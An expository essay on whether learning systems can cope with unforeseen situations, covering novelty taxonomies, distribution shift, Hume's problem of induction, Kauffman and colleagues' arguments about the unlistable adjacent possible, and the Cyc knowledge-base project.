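# Prior knowledge and the unforeseen: whether learning systems can cope with situations nobody anticipated

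## What makes a situation unforeseen

Prior knowledge is whatever a person, an organisation or a machine already holds when a situation arises, such as facts, rules, habits, a map or the parameters of a trained model. Sometimes that knowledge does not provide for the situation. Philosophers have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly under the heading of induction, and economists, biologists and computer scientists have since encountered versions of it. Could any body of encoded knowledge be large enough to cover every situation? If not, can a learning system respond well to situations its knowledge does not cover?

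Whether learning systems can cope with unforeseen situations depends a good deal on what "unforeseen" means. A lottery win and the first aeroplane are both unforeseen in some sense, but they have little else in common.

### Ten doors

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has a map that lists ten doors, each either open or shut. The map can represent 2^10 = 1,024 states of the building. These states are the robot's hypothesis space, the set of possibilities that a reasoner or learning system can represent and weigh. The robot plans every route and detour in response to one of them.

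The robot also needs a prior, which is a set of weights for how strongly it expects each state before it sees any evidence. A designer with no information might give every state the same weight, 1/1,024. A designer who knows that people mostly leave doors open might instead give each door a 0.9 probability of being open, independently of the others. The state with all ten doors open then gets a weight of about 0.35, and the state with all ten shut gets one in ten billion.

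Suppose the robot finds doors 1, 2 and 3 shut on a Sunday. One learning program might generalise to "all doors are shut on Sundays", another to "these three doors are shut on Sundays". Both fit the data. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data, and every learner needs one. The prior contains some of these assumptions. Under the second designer's prior, three shut doors give no information about a fourth, so that designer has already decided against the broader conclusion, perhaps without noticing.

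Now the robot turns a corner and finds doors 2, 5 and 9 shut and the rest open, an arrangement it has never encountered. It is one of the 1,024 possible arrangements, so the route planner can handle it like any other. This is novelty within a known space, where the case is new but the existing hypothesis space can already describe it.

Then the building's owner replaces door 5 with a revolving door. None of the 1,024 states describes the building any more, because a revolving door is never simply open or shut. The map needs a new value, and the planner probably needs a new action, since the robot has to time its entry. This is novelty beyond the known space, meaning a case that a system cannot describe without adding a new type, variable, action or goal. The robot may not detect the problem. Its door sensor will return "open" or "shut" depending on the position of the wings, and the planner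 will carry on with one of the 1,024 incorrect states.

A rare event is not unforeseen if somebody anticipated it. Witt (2009), in *Propositions About Novelty*, gives the example of a European state lottery that draws six balls from 49. Nobody can predict the next draw, and each of the 13,983,816 possible draws is very unlikely, but all of them can be listed in advance. Having all ten doors shut at once is the same kind of event.

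An event judged impossible is a different case. Suppose doors 7 and 8 form an airlock, and the designer, trusting the interlock, gives a prior weight of zero to the 256 states in which both are open. If the interlock fails, the robot can represent what has happened, but no amount of evidence will raise the probability of those states above zero. This is because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior weight by a factor that reflects the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. The designer can fix the airlock problem by changing the weights, but this won't work for the revolving door, because its weight is undefined rather than zero.

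### The level of description

Whether the revolving door lies outside the space depends on how one describes the building. If the robot's camera image replaces the map, with 640 × 480 pixels and 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256^307,200 possible images, a number about 740,000 digits long. These include every view of every revolving door and of every machine that nobody has invented yet, at least as it would look in grey at that resolution. A description in terms of atoms would be even more complete.

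A system can meet something new even when its description is fine enough to represent it. The robot's pixel space includes every image of a revolving door, but the robot cannot plan with pixels, because its goals concern rooms and parcels and its actions concern doorways. To plan, it needs a category that groups the images of a revolving door together and connects them with waiting for a gap and rolling through. A list of grey values does not provide that category.

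Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) wanted to explain what makes biological evolution or an economy open-ended, but found that earlier writers used the word "novelty" without defining it precisely. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, they propose measuring novelty relative to a model and a meta-model. The model is a description of the system, and the meta-model is the set of concepts from which such descriptions can be built. The meta-model relates to the model roughly as a map's key relates to the map.

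Three kinds of novelty follow. Variation stays within the model, as when a finch's beak gets longer or a price goes up. Innovation changes the model but uses only concepts already in the meta-model, as when a new species joins an ecosystem or a firm brings out a new product. Emergence changes the meta-model, because describing what happened requires a concept it lacked. The group's examples include single cells joining to form an animal and people pooling their resources to form a company.

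In the office building, a new arrangement of doors is a variation. An eleventh ordinary door is an innovation, and it doubles the number of states to 2,048. The revolving door also lies beyond the known space, but it is harder to classify. If "revolving" is a third value that door 5 can take, it is an innovation, and the space grows to 3 × 2^9 = 1,536 states. But one could also argue that the map can represent only things in fixed states, and that a revolving door is a process, in which passage depends on timing. The meta-model would then need a new concept, and Banzhaf and colleagues list the addition of processes to a meta-model of entities as a possible case of emergence.

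Their own cases also change category depending on how they are modeled. When a species dies out, a biologist can record a variation by setting its population to zero, or an innovation by deleting the species from the model. A storm is only a pattern in the atmosphere until it meets the legal definition of a hurricane. A government then treats it as an entity with a name and reconstruction funds.

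In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) kept the three kinds but renamed them exploratory, expansive and transformational, because "innovation" and "emergence" already have too many meanings. "Emergent", for example, more commonly describes a result of many interacting parts that is not apparent from a description of the parts. Taylor also disagreed with Banzhaf's group about how to classify later cases. For Banzhaf's group, only the first company ever founded is a case of emergence. The concept of a company is then added to the meta-model, so the second company is an innovation. Taylor compares each case with the original model, so later companies keep the same label as the first, because each opens up new possibilities nearby. According to the review *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, if the model is allowed to grow, exploring the space enlarged by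 an innovation is only variation, and the system needs a further innovation to stay open-ended.

Taylor cautions that even a fixed space can be so large that evolution could not visit all its worthwhile points within the lifetime of the universe. Three hundred doors would give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A situation can therefore lie within the known space even if nobody has examined it or ever will.

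### Why novelty resists theory

Witt, an economist, considers the same distinction from the viewpoint of someone who has to predict. He defines novelty as something unknown until someone discovers or creates it. It may be new to everyone or only to one domain. For example, in 1709 the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger found a way to make white porcelain, which was new to Europe although China had used the recipe since ancient times. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to supply knowledge in advance, because the robot's manufacturer could have put revolving doors on the map if they were new only to the robot, but not if they were new to everyone.

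According to Witt, new ideas take two operations. A generative operation recombines existing elements, and an interpretative operation works out what, if anything, the combination means. For example, kiosks and petrol stations both keep long hours, but kiosks sell convenience goods and petrol stations sell petrol. Swapping what they sell produces "kiosks sell petrol" and "petrol stations sell convenience goods", which are only strings of words until someone recognizes them as business ideas. American convenience chains began to sell petrol in the 1960s, and European petrol stations began to sell convenience goods about a decade later.

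The result cannot be deduced from the premises, which is a problem for theory. Nobody knows the meaning until somebody has taken the time to carry out the operations. Probability theory does not solve this problem, because it needs a list of outcomes to assign probabilities to. Witt holds that uncertainty is ordinary probability only when, as in the lottery, the list exists and everybody knows what each outcome would mean. A biologist may estimate the chance that the next organism belongs to a new species, but has no comparable basis for estimating the species' properties. Rating events beforehand by how surprising they would be, as the economist G. L. S. Shackle suggested, does not help either, because people can only rate what they have already imagined. In advance, the degree of novelty can only be ranked as minimal, maximal or somewhere in between.

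Two parts of Witt's argument are weaker than the rest. He claims that machines can perform the generative operation but that only a human mind can interpret, mainly because nobody yet understands how minds do it. That gap in knowledge, as it stood in 2009, does not show that a machine cannot interpret. One of his examples also seems misplaced. In the baker transformation, one squashes a square to half its height and twice its length, cuts it in the middle, stacks the halves and repeats. It soon becomes very hard to work out where two neighbouring points will end up without running through the steps. Witt argues that probability cannot deal with this because there is no list of outcomes. But the possible outcomes are the points of the square, and mathematicians routinely assign probabilities over a square. By the standard of the ten doors, this is novelty within a known space.

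### The edges of the training data

Machine-learning researchers make a similar but not identical distinction, between cases that come from the same distribution as the training data and cases that don't, which they call out-of-distribution. The training distribution is the probability of each kind of case in the data a system learned from, and its support is the set of cases with a probability above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the standard theory as a contract under which training cases and test cases come from the same distribution. Deployment often breaks this contract, for example when a medical model moves to another hospital or a vision system gets a new camera and a new climate.

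*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies that label whenever the two distributions differ at all. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards, warns that the label alone does not identify what changed. The change could be in the starting conditions, the sensors, the way the world responds to actions, the rewards, or several of these.

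Suppose the robot learned from six months in the building, during which the caretaker kept door 4 locked. In winter, people shut more doors. Some arrangements become more common and others rarer, but none is new, so this changes their frequencies but not the support. Then the caretaker unlocks door 4. The 512 states in which it stands open had probability zero in training, so they lie outside the support. But they are still among the 1,024 states in the hypothesis space, unlike the revolving door, which falls outside both.

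In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed every arithmetic program with up to six operators that a small grammar allows. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to reconstruct a program from 1,000 of its inputs and outputs. In one test they changed how often different programs appeared, but not which programs could appear. In another they trained on programs from the central 80% of the program space and tested on the outer 20%. Performance dropped by more than 30% when the models had to write programs of unfamiliar structure. Those programs were still legal expressions in the same grammar, so even the harder test used only programs that the experimenters had already listed.

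Other distinctions concern the relation between an input X and the right answer Y. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) differs between training and use, but P(Y|X), the rule that links inputs to answers, stays the same. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, distinguishes this from a semantic shift, in which the labels themselves had probability zero in training. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, if an electrician rewires the building so that the green lamp means "shut" instead of "open", the robot drives into the door even though every input is familiar.

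### Hume's problem

The green lamp example resembles an older problem. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume asked what reasoning leads people from the fact that bread has nourished them to the expectation that the next similar-looking loaf will too. It cannot be a proof, because a loaf that fails to nourish involves no contradiction. An argument from experience would be circular, because every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and classifies many replies to Hume by which of these two objections they dispute. Bakshi's *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* examines a recent line of reply that uses results from machine learning to argue that induction is the optimal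 policy, which is a weaker claim than that it will succeed. Hume did not want people to give up such expectations, which he attributed to habit.

Hume's loaf will either nourish or not, and both outcomes are on the list, so even a robot with a complete map would face his problem. He was more pessimistic about what reason could reveal about wholly new objects. Adam, on his first day and with perfect powers of reason, could not have worked out from the look of clear running water that he might drown in it, however long he looked.

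### Four positions

Writers on the subject take four positions. *Creative evolution in economics* (Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman, 2023) argues that nobody can list every future possibility in advance, just as nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, so no fixed space of possibilities will ever be enough. Others hold that a large enough body of encoded knowledge would do, because new situations consist mostly of familiar parts. A third group holds that the ability to learn matters more than the knowledge a system starts with. Finally, some engineers and researchers assume that any system's knowledge will fail somewhere, and want systems that detect the failure and adapt to it.

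## The view that future possibilities cannot be listed in advance

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued for more than two decades that life keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand. He has developed the argument with colleagues including the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil, the computer scientist Andrea Roli, and the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger. The argument began as a claim about what anyone can know in advance. The group later added a claim about what computers can do, which is harder to defend.

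### From billiards to swim bladders

The argument starts from the way physicists make predictions. The edges of a billiard table determine which positions the balls can have. Each possible combination of the balls' positions and momenta is a state of the system, and the set of all these states is called its phase space. A physicist who knows the laws of motion and the starting state can calculate the path the system will take through that space. The phase space corresponds to the delivery robot's 1,024 arrangements of doors, except that it is continuous.

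Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution has no fixed space of possibilities, because the quantities that matter for survival keep changing. Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish hover without sinking or rising. On their account, it developed from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, and a sac holding both air and water could then help a fish keep its depth. From then on, the ratio of air to water in the sac affected which fish survived, but a biologist describing the earlier fish would have had no reason to include that ratio.

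Kauffman and Roli (2021) point out in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that feathers, similarly, first kept animals warm and only later served for flight. Jaw bones of early vertebrates became bones of the middle ear. Biologists call such a change of function a preadaptation or an exaptation.

Kauffman calls whatever lies one step away from what exists now the "adjacent possible". It included the swim bladder once there were lungfish, and then a worm or bacterium that lives only inside swim bladders once those existed. Selection favoured the swim bladder because it helped fish, and the new home for worms was a by-product. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm but does not cause it, since whether any worm ever comes to live there depends on chance mutations. Other researchers have modelled the adjacent possible with an urn, in which drawing a colour for the first time adds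 further new colours.

Longo's group thinks that even the adjacent possibilities cannot all be listed. For example, they think nobody could name every preadaptation that might occur in humans over the next three million years, because nobody can name all the environments in which selection might act, or say beforehand which features of which organisms will matter. Even if somebody wrote such a list, nobody could tell whether it was complete.

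Physicists already work with spaces that grow. Describing n gas particles takes 6n numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum, and n changes if the container leaks. Longo and colleagues reply that an extra particle is of a known kind with known properties, so the physicist is missing only the number of particles. In the office building example, the extra particle would be an eleventh ordinary door, while the swim bladder is more like the revolving door, which is a new kind of door.

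One argument for this view supports it less than the others do. There are 20 amino acids, so there are 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. Kauffman and Roli imagine every particle in the universe making one such protein at every tick of the shortest physical timescale, and say it would take 10^37 times the age of the universe to make them all. Their own figures (10^80 particles, 10^43 ticks per second and 10^17 seconds) give closer to 10^120 times. In either case, most of these proteins will never exist, and which ones do depends on history. But a short program could list them all if it had enough time, so any new protein of this length belongs to a space of possibilities that is already known. Longo's group makes a related point about glass, which also never reaches most of its possible states even though its phase space stays fixed.

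### The uses of a screwdriver

The argument about computers depends on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the uses that an object or situation offers to a particular agent with particular aims. Kauffman and Roli ask how many uses a screwdriver has. A person can use it to turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They can also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Short-circuiting an electrical connection was not a possible use in 1265, and nobody knows what people will do with a screwdriver in the next thousand years.

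They conclude that the number of uses is indefinite, meaning that it is not a specific number such as 17 and nobody can show that it is infinite. Unlike the whole numbers, the uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one use from another. For example, an engine block can serve as a paperweight, but it does not follow that its corners will crack a coconut.

Kauffman and Roli infer from these properties that the uses do not form a set in the mathematical sense. Two sets are identical if they have the same members, and nobody can prove once and for all what the members of "the uses of a screwdriver" are. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that every set can be put in order, but the uses have no order. Since most of mathematics rests on sets, they conclude that numbers, equations and probabilities do not apply to the appearance of new uses. They accept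 that biologists can model existing organisms and that somebody may invent a different kind of mathematics for the rest.

These properties do not imply that the uses fail to form a set. Whether a collection is a set does not depend on what anyone can prove about its members. Nobody knows, for example, whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), but they still form a set. The axiom of choice requires only that some ordering exist, however arbitrary, and alphabetical order would do for descriptions of uses. The members of a set also do not have to follow from one another. The names in a telephone directory form a set, although nobody can deduce one name from the next.

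Kauffman and Roli have a better reply, which is that the future uses and the words for them do not exist yet, so there is nothing to put into a set. They compare this with intuitionistic mathematics, in which a real number is a process that unfolds step by step and is never complete. The position is coherent, but tomorrow's coin toss does not exist yet either, and people can assign probabilities to it because they know the two possible outcomes. The argument therefore still depends on the claim that future uses cannot be listed, and set theory adds little to it.

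### Borges's library

In one sense, the list is easy to write. It consists of every string of 100 characters made from the 26 letters and a space. There are 27^100 of these, or about 10^143, and they include every use of a screwdriver that anyone will ever describe in English within 100 characters. New words add nothing to the list because people spell them with the same letters, so a sentence about short circuits was already among the possible strings in 1265.

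Kauffman and Roli discuss a physical version of this objection, in which evolution is a path through a huge but fixed space of detailed states. They answer that explanations in biology run from the whole to the parts. Hearts exist because they pump blood, which helped animals with hearts survive. A biologist can give this explanation after hearts have appeared, but could not have used it to predict them. This is a fair point about explanation, but the heart still lies within the space of detailed states, since its atoms have positions and momenta like any others.

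They also use an example from Montévil that answers the objection about strings more directly. Jorge Luis Borges wrote a story about a library that holds every possible 410-page book, nearly all of them gibberish. A real book differs from a random sequence of letters in the meaning a reader gives it, which depends on the reader's experience and surroundings. The library contains a manual for every future invention, but it gives no help in finding one. A reader in 1265 who came across the page on short circuits could not have told it from nonsense. The delivery robot had the same trouble with its camera images.

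This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a complete language amounts to complete knowledge. But it changes the claim from nobody being able to list the possibilities to nobody being able to pick out in advance the ones that will matter. People often pick them out by trying things. With a battery, a wire and a screwdriver, the reader in 1265 could have learned what the page meant.

Kauffman and Roli also raise the objection that biologists could perhaps study evolution as physicists study other systems, using approximate theories whose errors they can estimate. They reply that estimating an error requires probabilities, which, as Witt also argued, require a list of outcomes. A weather forecaster can at least say how fast the errors grow, but nobody can say how wrong a forecast of evolution will be if it leaves out a variable that does not matter yet, such as how well an elephant can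 shower itself with its trunk. Their argument seems right for particular inventions, but it may be too pessimistic about general patterns. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar eyes.

The other objection comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Kauffman and Roli answer that they are talking about what is impossible for humans, who would not even know which functions to include in the calculation. But if humans cannot list the future possibilities, the lack of a list gives them no advantage over machines.

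### Popper's argument

Karl Popper argued for a similar limit on prediction without using biology or set theory. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Predicting the content of a future theory would mean working it out today, so it would no longer be a future theory. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper applied the argument to calculating machines as well as scientists, holding that no predictor can predict its own future results because the prediction would arrive too late.

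The argument still allows many kinds of forecast. One can predict that somebody will find a prime number larger than the largest now known, without knowing which number it will be. One person can also foresee another's discovery, as a Chinese potter in 1700 could have foreseen that Böttger would work out how to make porcelain. But nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance if it is new to everyone. This is a serious limit on prior knowledge. It applies equally to people and machines, and it does not stop either from making the discovery. Popper thought that knowledge grows when people make guesses and test them.

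### Can an algorithm improvise?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, claim that organisms can find and exploit new affordances but algorithms cannot. One of their examples is jury-rigging. Someone with a leaking ceiling wraps a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuffs it into the hole and holds it in place with duct tape. The person starts without a plan and uses properties of the cork and the rag that have little to do with their normal purposes.

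They argue that a computer program cannot do this, because it works by deduction within a predefined ontology (a set of objects, properties and permitted operations). Suppose a planning program has to open a coconut and has an engine block available. It can find the solution only if its ontology states that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. The group compares the program's world to Lego bricks, which allow a huge number of combinations, all determined by how the bricks fit together. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can ignore the fittings, and the possibilities become indefinite. The researchers conclude that algorithms cannot jury-rig, that organisms are not Turing machines (idealized computers), and that the current algorithmic approach to AI cannot achieve general intelligence.

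The lack of a complete list is not enough to support this conclusion. In some cases no list can be complete, yet a simple procedure always finds something that is not on a given list. For any list of endless sequences of 0s and 1s, the procedure takes the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, then changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. The result differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place. Georg Cantor used this procedure in the nineteenth century to prove that no such list is complete.

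Roli and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. But Gödel's proof is also constructive: given the rules of such a system, a program can write out a truth that cannot be proved from them. The lack of a complete list therefore does not imply that no procedure can find new items. These procedures produce only more digits or more sentences, however, so they do not show that a machine could discover that an engine block can crack a coconut.

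The additional premise is that everything a program produces was already implicit in what it started with. This is plausible for a program that runs in isolation, but one with a camera and a motor keeps receiving new premises from the world. The group considers this case too, imagining a robot that has to open coconuts, cannot break them by throwing them at a wall, and has only an engine block to work with. By moving at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would also need some way to tell that this matters, while the fact that the block moved to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps, none of which looks like progress, the robot has only luck to rely on.

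They are right that such a search could take a very long time. But a robot that can detect an open coconut does not have to know beforehand which property will open it. It can try things and keep what works. Fish acquired the swim bladder without foresight, through accidental variation and selection of the variants that helped, so lack of foresight cannot be what prevents the robot from finding a new function. Whether the robot could also form the concept of a hard, sharp corner from its sensor readings is a separate problem about how machines invent concepts.

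Roli and colleagues consider several objections. One is that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, finds patterns that nobody defined in advance. They reply that the training set-up still implicitly defines an ontology, and that the designers choose the function the system maximizes. Another objection is that chess programs surprise their makers. They answer that every move still follows from the rules, and that people fail to predict the program only because the calculation is too long for them. They are sympathetic to a third objection, which concerns future designs. They claim only that the current algorithmic approach will fail, and they suggest that robots built from living cells might succeed.

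The fourth objection is that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a good imitation. They reply that their account of organisms is the better theory because it also explains how living things maintain and repair themselves, though they admit that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in the laboratory. This reply may be enough for their purposes, but a system that gets the coconut open or the parcel delivered has coped with the unforeseen situation, even if it only imitates improvising.

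The reply about deep learning has a different weakness, which is the word "implicitly". Whatever new use a machine finds, a critic can say afterwards that it was implicit in the training data or the design. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, for example, Jaeger (2023) holds that the correlations large language models find were in the data all along, though hidden from human observers. By the same standard, every human invention would have been implicit in human anatomy, upbringing and the laws of physics. No experiment could then disprove the claim that algorithms never find anything new, but the claim would no longer distinguish algorithms from people.

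Roli and colleagues have some evidence from simulated evolution. In Avida, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete, some evolve to exploit new food sources or live off other organisms. Roli and colleagues point out that the programmers had already made those food sources edible, and that such simulations tend to stop growing more complex after a while. This suggests that a simple artificial world eventually stops producing anything new. A robot working in a real building would not have that problem, because its surroundings contain far more than its designers put into its program.

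### Machines and unusual uses

In the alternate uses task, a standard psychological test of this ability, people name as many uncommon uses of an everyday object as they can. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave it to 256 people and three chatbots. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, partly because many people also gave poor ones, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' best.

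Naming a new use for an object is easier than making that use work. Tian and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,600 practical problems for *MacGyver* that call for using objects in unconventional ways, and gave them to people and to language models. People did well on familiar tasks and worse on those that needed specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions.

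These results count against the claim that algorithms cannot propose unconventional uses. They do less to settle the dispute over novelty, because people have written a lot about uses for a rope or a candle, and most of it may have been in the models' training data. The physically impossible proposals also fit the group's emphasis on bodily contact with the world. But both studies used language models that are several years old and much weaker than those of 2026, and the models could not test their proposals. A better test would give a robot an unfamiliar object and a problem with no recorded solution, and let it experiment.

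### Judging what is relevant

Jaeger's later work relies less on the claim that possibilities cannot be listed and more on the problem of deciding what is relevant. Before people can mend a leak, for example, they have to notice that the wet patch matters and that the colour of the wallpaper does not. Jaeger borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, in which every problem is well defined, and large worlds, in which information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. He argues that organisms live in a large world, while an algorithm is confined to a small one made up of its code, its data and the machine it runs on, so the problem of relevance never arises for it.

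Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, support this view with a regress argument. To search for a solution, an algorithm needs a search space, and somebody has to decide which features of the situation belong in it. If an algorithm decides, that is another search problem, which needs its own search space, and so on without end. Even a bacterium can pick out what is relevant to it, so they conclude that organisms must do this by some process that is not an algorithm. They call this an incompleteness argument, but accept that algorithms can partly imitate the process.

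The regress shows that an agent cannot work out everything by explicit search, but a computational process might still stop the regress. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from toxins because its ancestors that did so survived, and it does not need to search for a frame first. Training might give a neural network a similar starting point without any programmer listing the relevant features.

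Jaeger would answer that the network's goals still come from outside. A bacterium has to work to stay in existence, which makes some things good or bad for it, whereas one can store a program for years and reload it unharmed. This difference may well decide whether a machine can have goals of its own, but it matters less for a machine with a job. A delivery robot gets its goals from its employer, and these are enough to make the gap between the wings of a revolving door relevant and the colour of the glass irrelevant. The lack of its own goals would matter more if the robot had to decide whether delivering parcels was still worthwhile during a fire.

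Landgrebe and Smith make a related argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2023) replies that they show only that known mathematical techniques fail, which is a practical impossibility and not a logical one. He also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model. Human drivers make mistakes, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents. This second point also applies to Jaeger's group. They may be right that every formal model of a living thing leaves something out, but a machine with an incomplete model can still act sensibly in most situations, as people do.

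Jaeger has kept his position as the technology has changed. In a July 2026 podcast interview, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), he said that current AI plainly solves problems but cannot judge which problems are worth solving, because nothing is good or bad for it. He agreed that engineers might one day build a device with judgment, but said it would need hardware that maintains and rebuilds itself, and he sees no sign of that coming soon. He also expects companies that replace their staff with AI to find that it lacks judgment. Observation could show this prediction to be wrong, unlike the claim about what is implicit in a program.

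## The view that enough encoded knowledge would suffice

Most surprises are less novel than the first swim bladder. A traveller whose train stops in a tunnel may never have been in that tunnel before, but knowing about guards, emergency lights and mobile phones is usually enough to cope. On this view, the way to handle surprises is to have more knowledge. Some researchers have tried to write it down by hand, and others train large models on as much text as they can get. The mathematical ideal is a predictor that starts with every hypothesis a computer could work with.

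### Writing common sense by hand

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started with programs that looked for interesting mathematics by applying a few hundred rules of thumb. They made some early discoveries but then stopped finding new ones, and he concluded that programs need far more knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) developed this conclusion into the Breadth Hypothesis, which says that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must be able to fall back on more and more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant subjects.

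Suppose the delivery robot had that kind of knowledge when it reached the revolving door. It would have no rule for revolving doors, but it might have a general rule that moving objects can trap things, and another that a gap that closes in a regular motion will open again. It might also know about turnstiles. Together, this knowledge could get it through the door.

In 1984 Lenat began to build Cyc, a database of the knowledge that people take for granted. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: people have to be awake to eat; one can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader already knows them. By 1995 the team had put in a person-century of work and written about a million of these statements in a formal language that a program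 can reason with.

Cyc, the best-known attempt to encode knowledge by hand, was meant as a foundation for learning, not a complete record of knowledge. Lenat thought that one learns things close to what one already knows, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn almost nothing. For example, a program cannot tell which kind of pen is meant in "the box is in the pen" unless it knows roughly how big boxes and pens are. The million statements were supposed to give Cyc enough knowledge to build on, and Lenat planned for it to learn increasingly by reading from the mid-1990s.

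Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the team chose what to write. Staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", it refers to the barn. From this example, staff could record that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalised each fact as far as they could, so that "different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts".

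Generalising lets a limited number of rules cover cases that nobody has considered. For 10,000 kinds of living thing, it would take on the order of 100 million rules, one for each pair, to state separately that a moose is not a mouse, a mouse is not an oak, and so on. The team instead gave Cyc the biologists' family tree and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a branch of the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from the whole database could produce tens of billions of new conclusions.

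Some of these conclusions were useful as well as new. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links between mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of known causes that could explain each link. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation through a nearby gene, a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check in their records. Nobody had put these familiar pieces together before, so the case shows how encoded knowledge can deal with novelty within a known space.

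A database may imply an answer that no program can find in time. By 2023 Cyc had over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, each fast on one kind of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. It also had a general theorem prover, which in principle could handle any question the modules could not. Lenat admits in a footnote that the team had switched the prover off about ten years earlier, because it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. When a new application proved too slow, the team asked human experts how they solved such problems quickly, and often wrote another module. The part of Cyc that was supposed to cope with unforeseen questions therefore did not work, and people had to adapt the system themselves.

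Cyc never reached the stage where it could mostly teach itself. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported in 2016, 31 years into the project, that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use. By 2023, it had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and contained tens of millions of hand-written statements, yet Lenat and Marcus concede that its knowledge was "often not deep and broad enough". They proposed joining it to language models, which could suggest new statements for Cyc to check. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the cost at 200 million dollars and calls the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

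Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, is kinder to Cyc, calling it a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, does not expect anyone to use Cyc as a drop-in replacement for language models, but in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* he maintains that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. Cyc's software was also proprietary, which *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests as a possible reason for its lukewarm reception. Being proprietary also made Cyc hard for outsiders to test. The project is strong evidence that writing common sense by hand is too slow, but weaker evidence about what enough encoded knowledge could do, since Cyc may never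 have had enough.

### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

Cyc also faced a problem that a larger team would not have solved. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that nobody can write down all the conditions under which an action works. To cross a river in a rowing boat, one needs unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks, and the boat must not leak or be chained to the bank. However long the list gets, anyone can add another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

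The robot has the same trouble with the rule "if a door is open, drive through it". The rule fails if the floor is wet, if someone has stretched a cable across the doorway, or if the doorway is only a painting. The designer could add "unless something prevents it", which makes the rule true but useless, because the robot would not know what to check.

McCarthy's solution was to let a program assume that things are normal unless it has information to the contrary. Similarly, nearly all of Cyc's statements were true only by default, and could have exceptions, which could have their own exceptions. In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples, teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers are an exception. A particular gym teacher may be an exception to that, and so might the same teacher while recovering from an injury. When arguments conflicted, Cyc generally used the more specific one.

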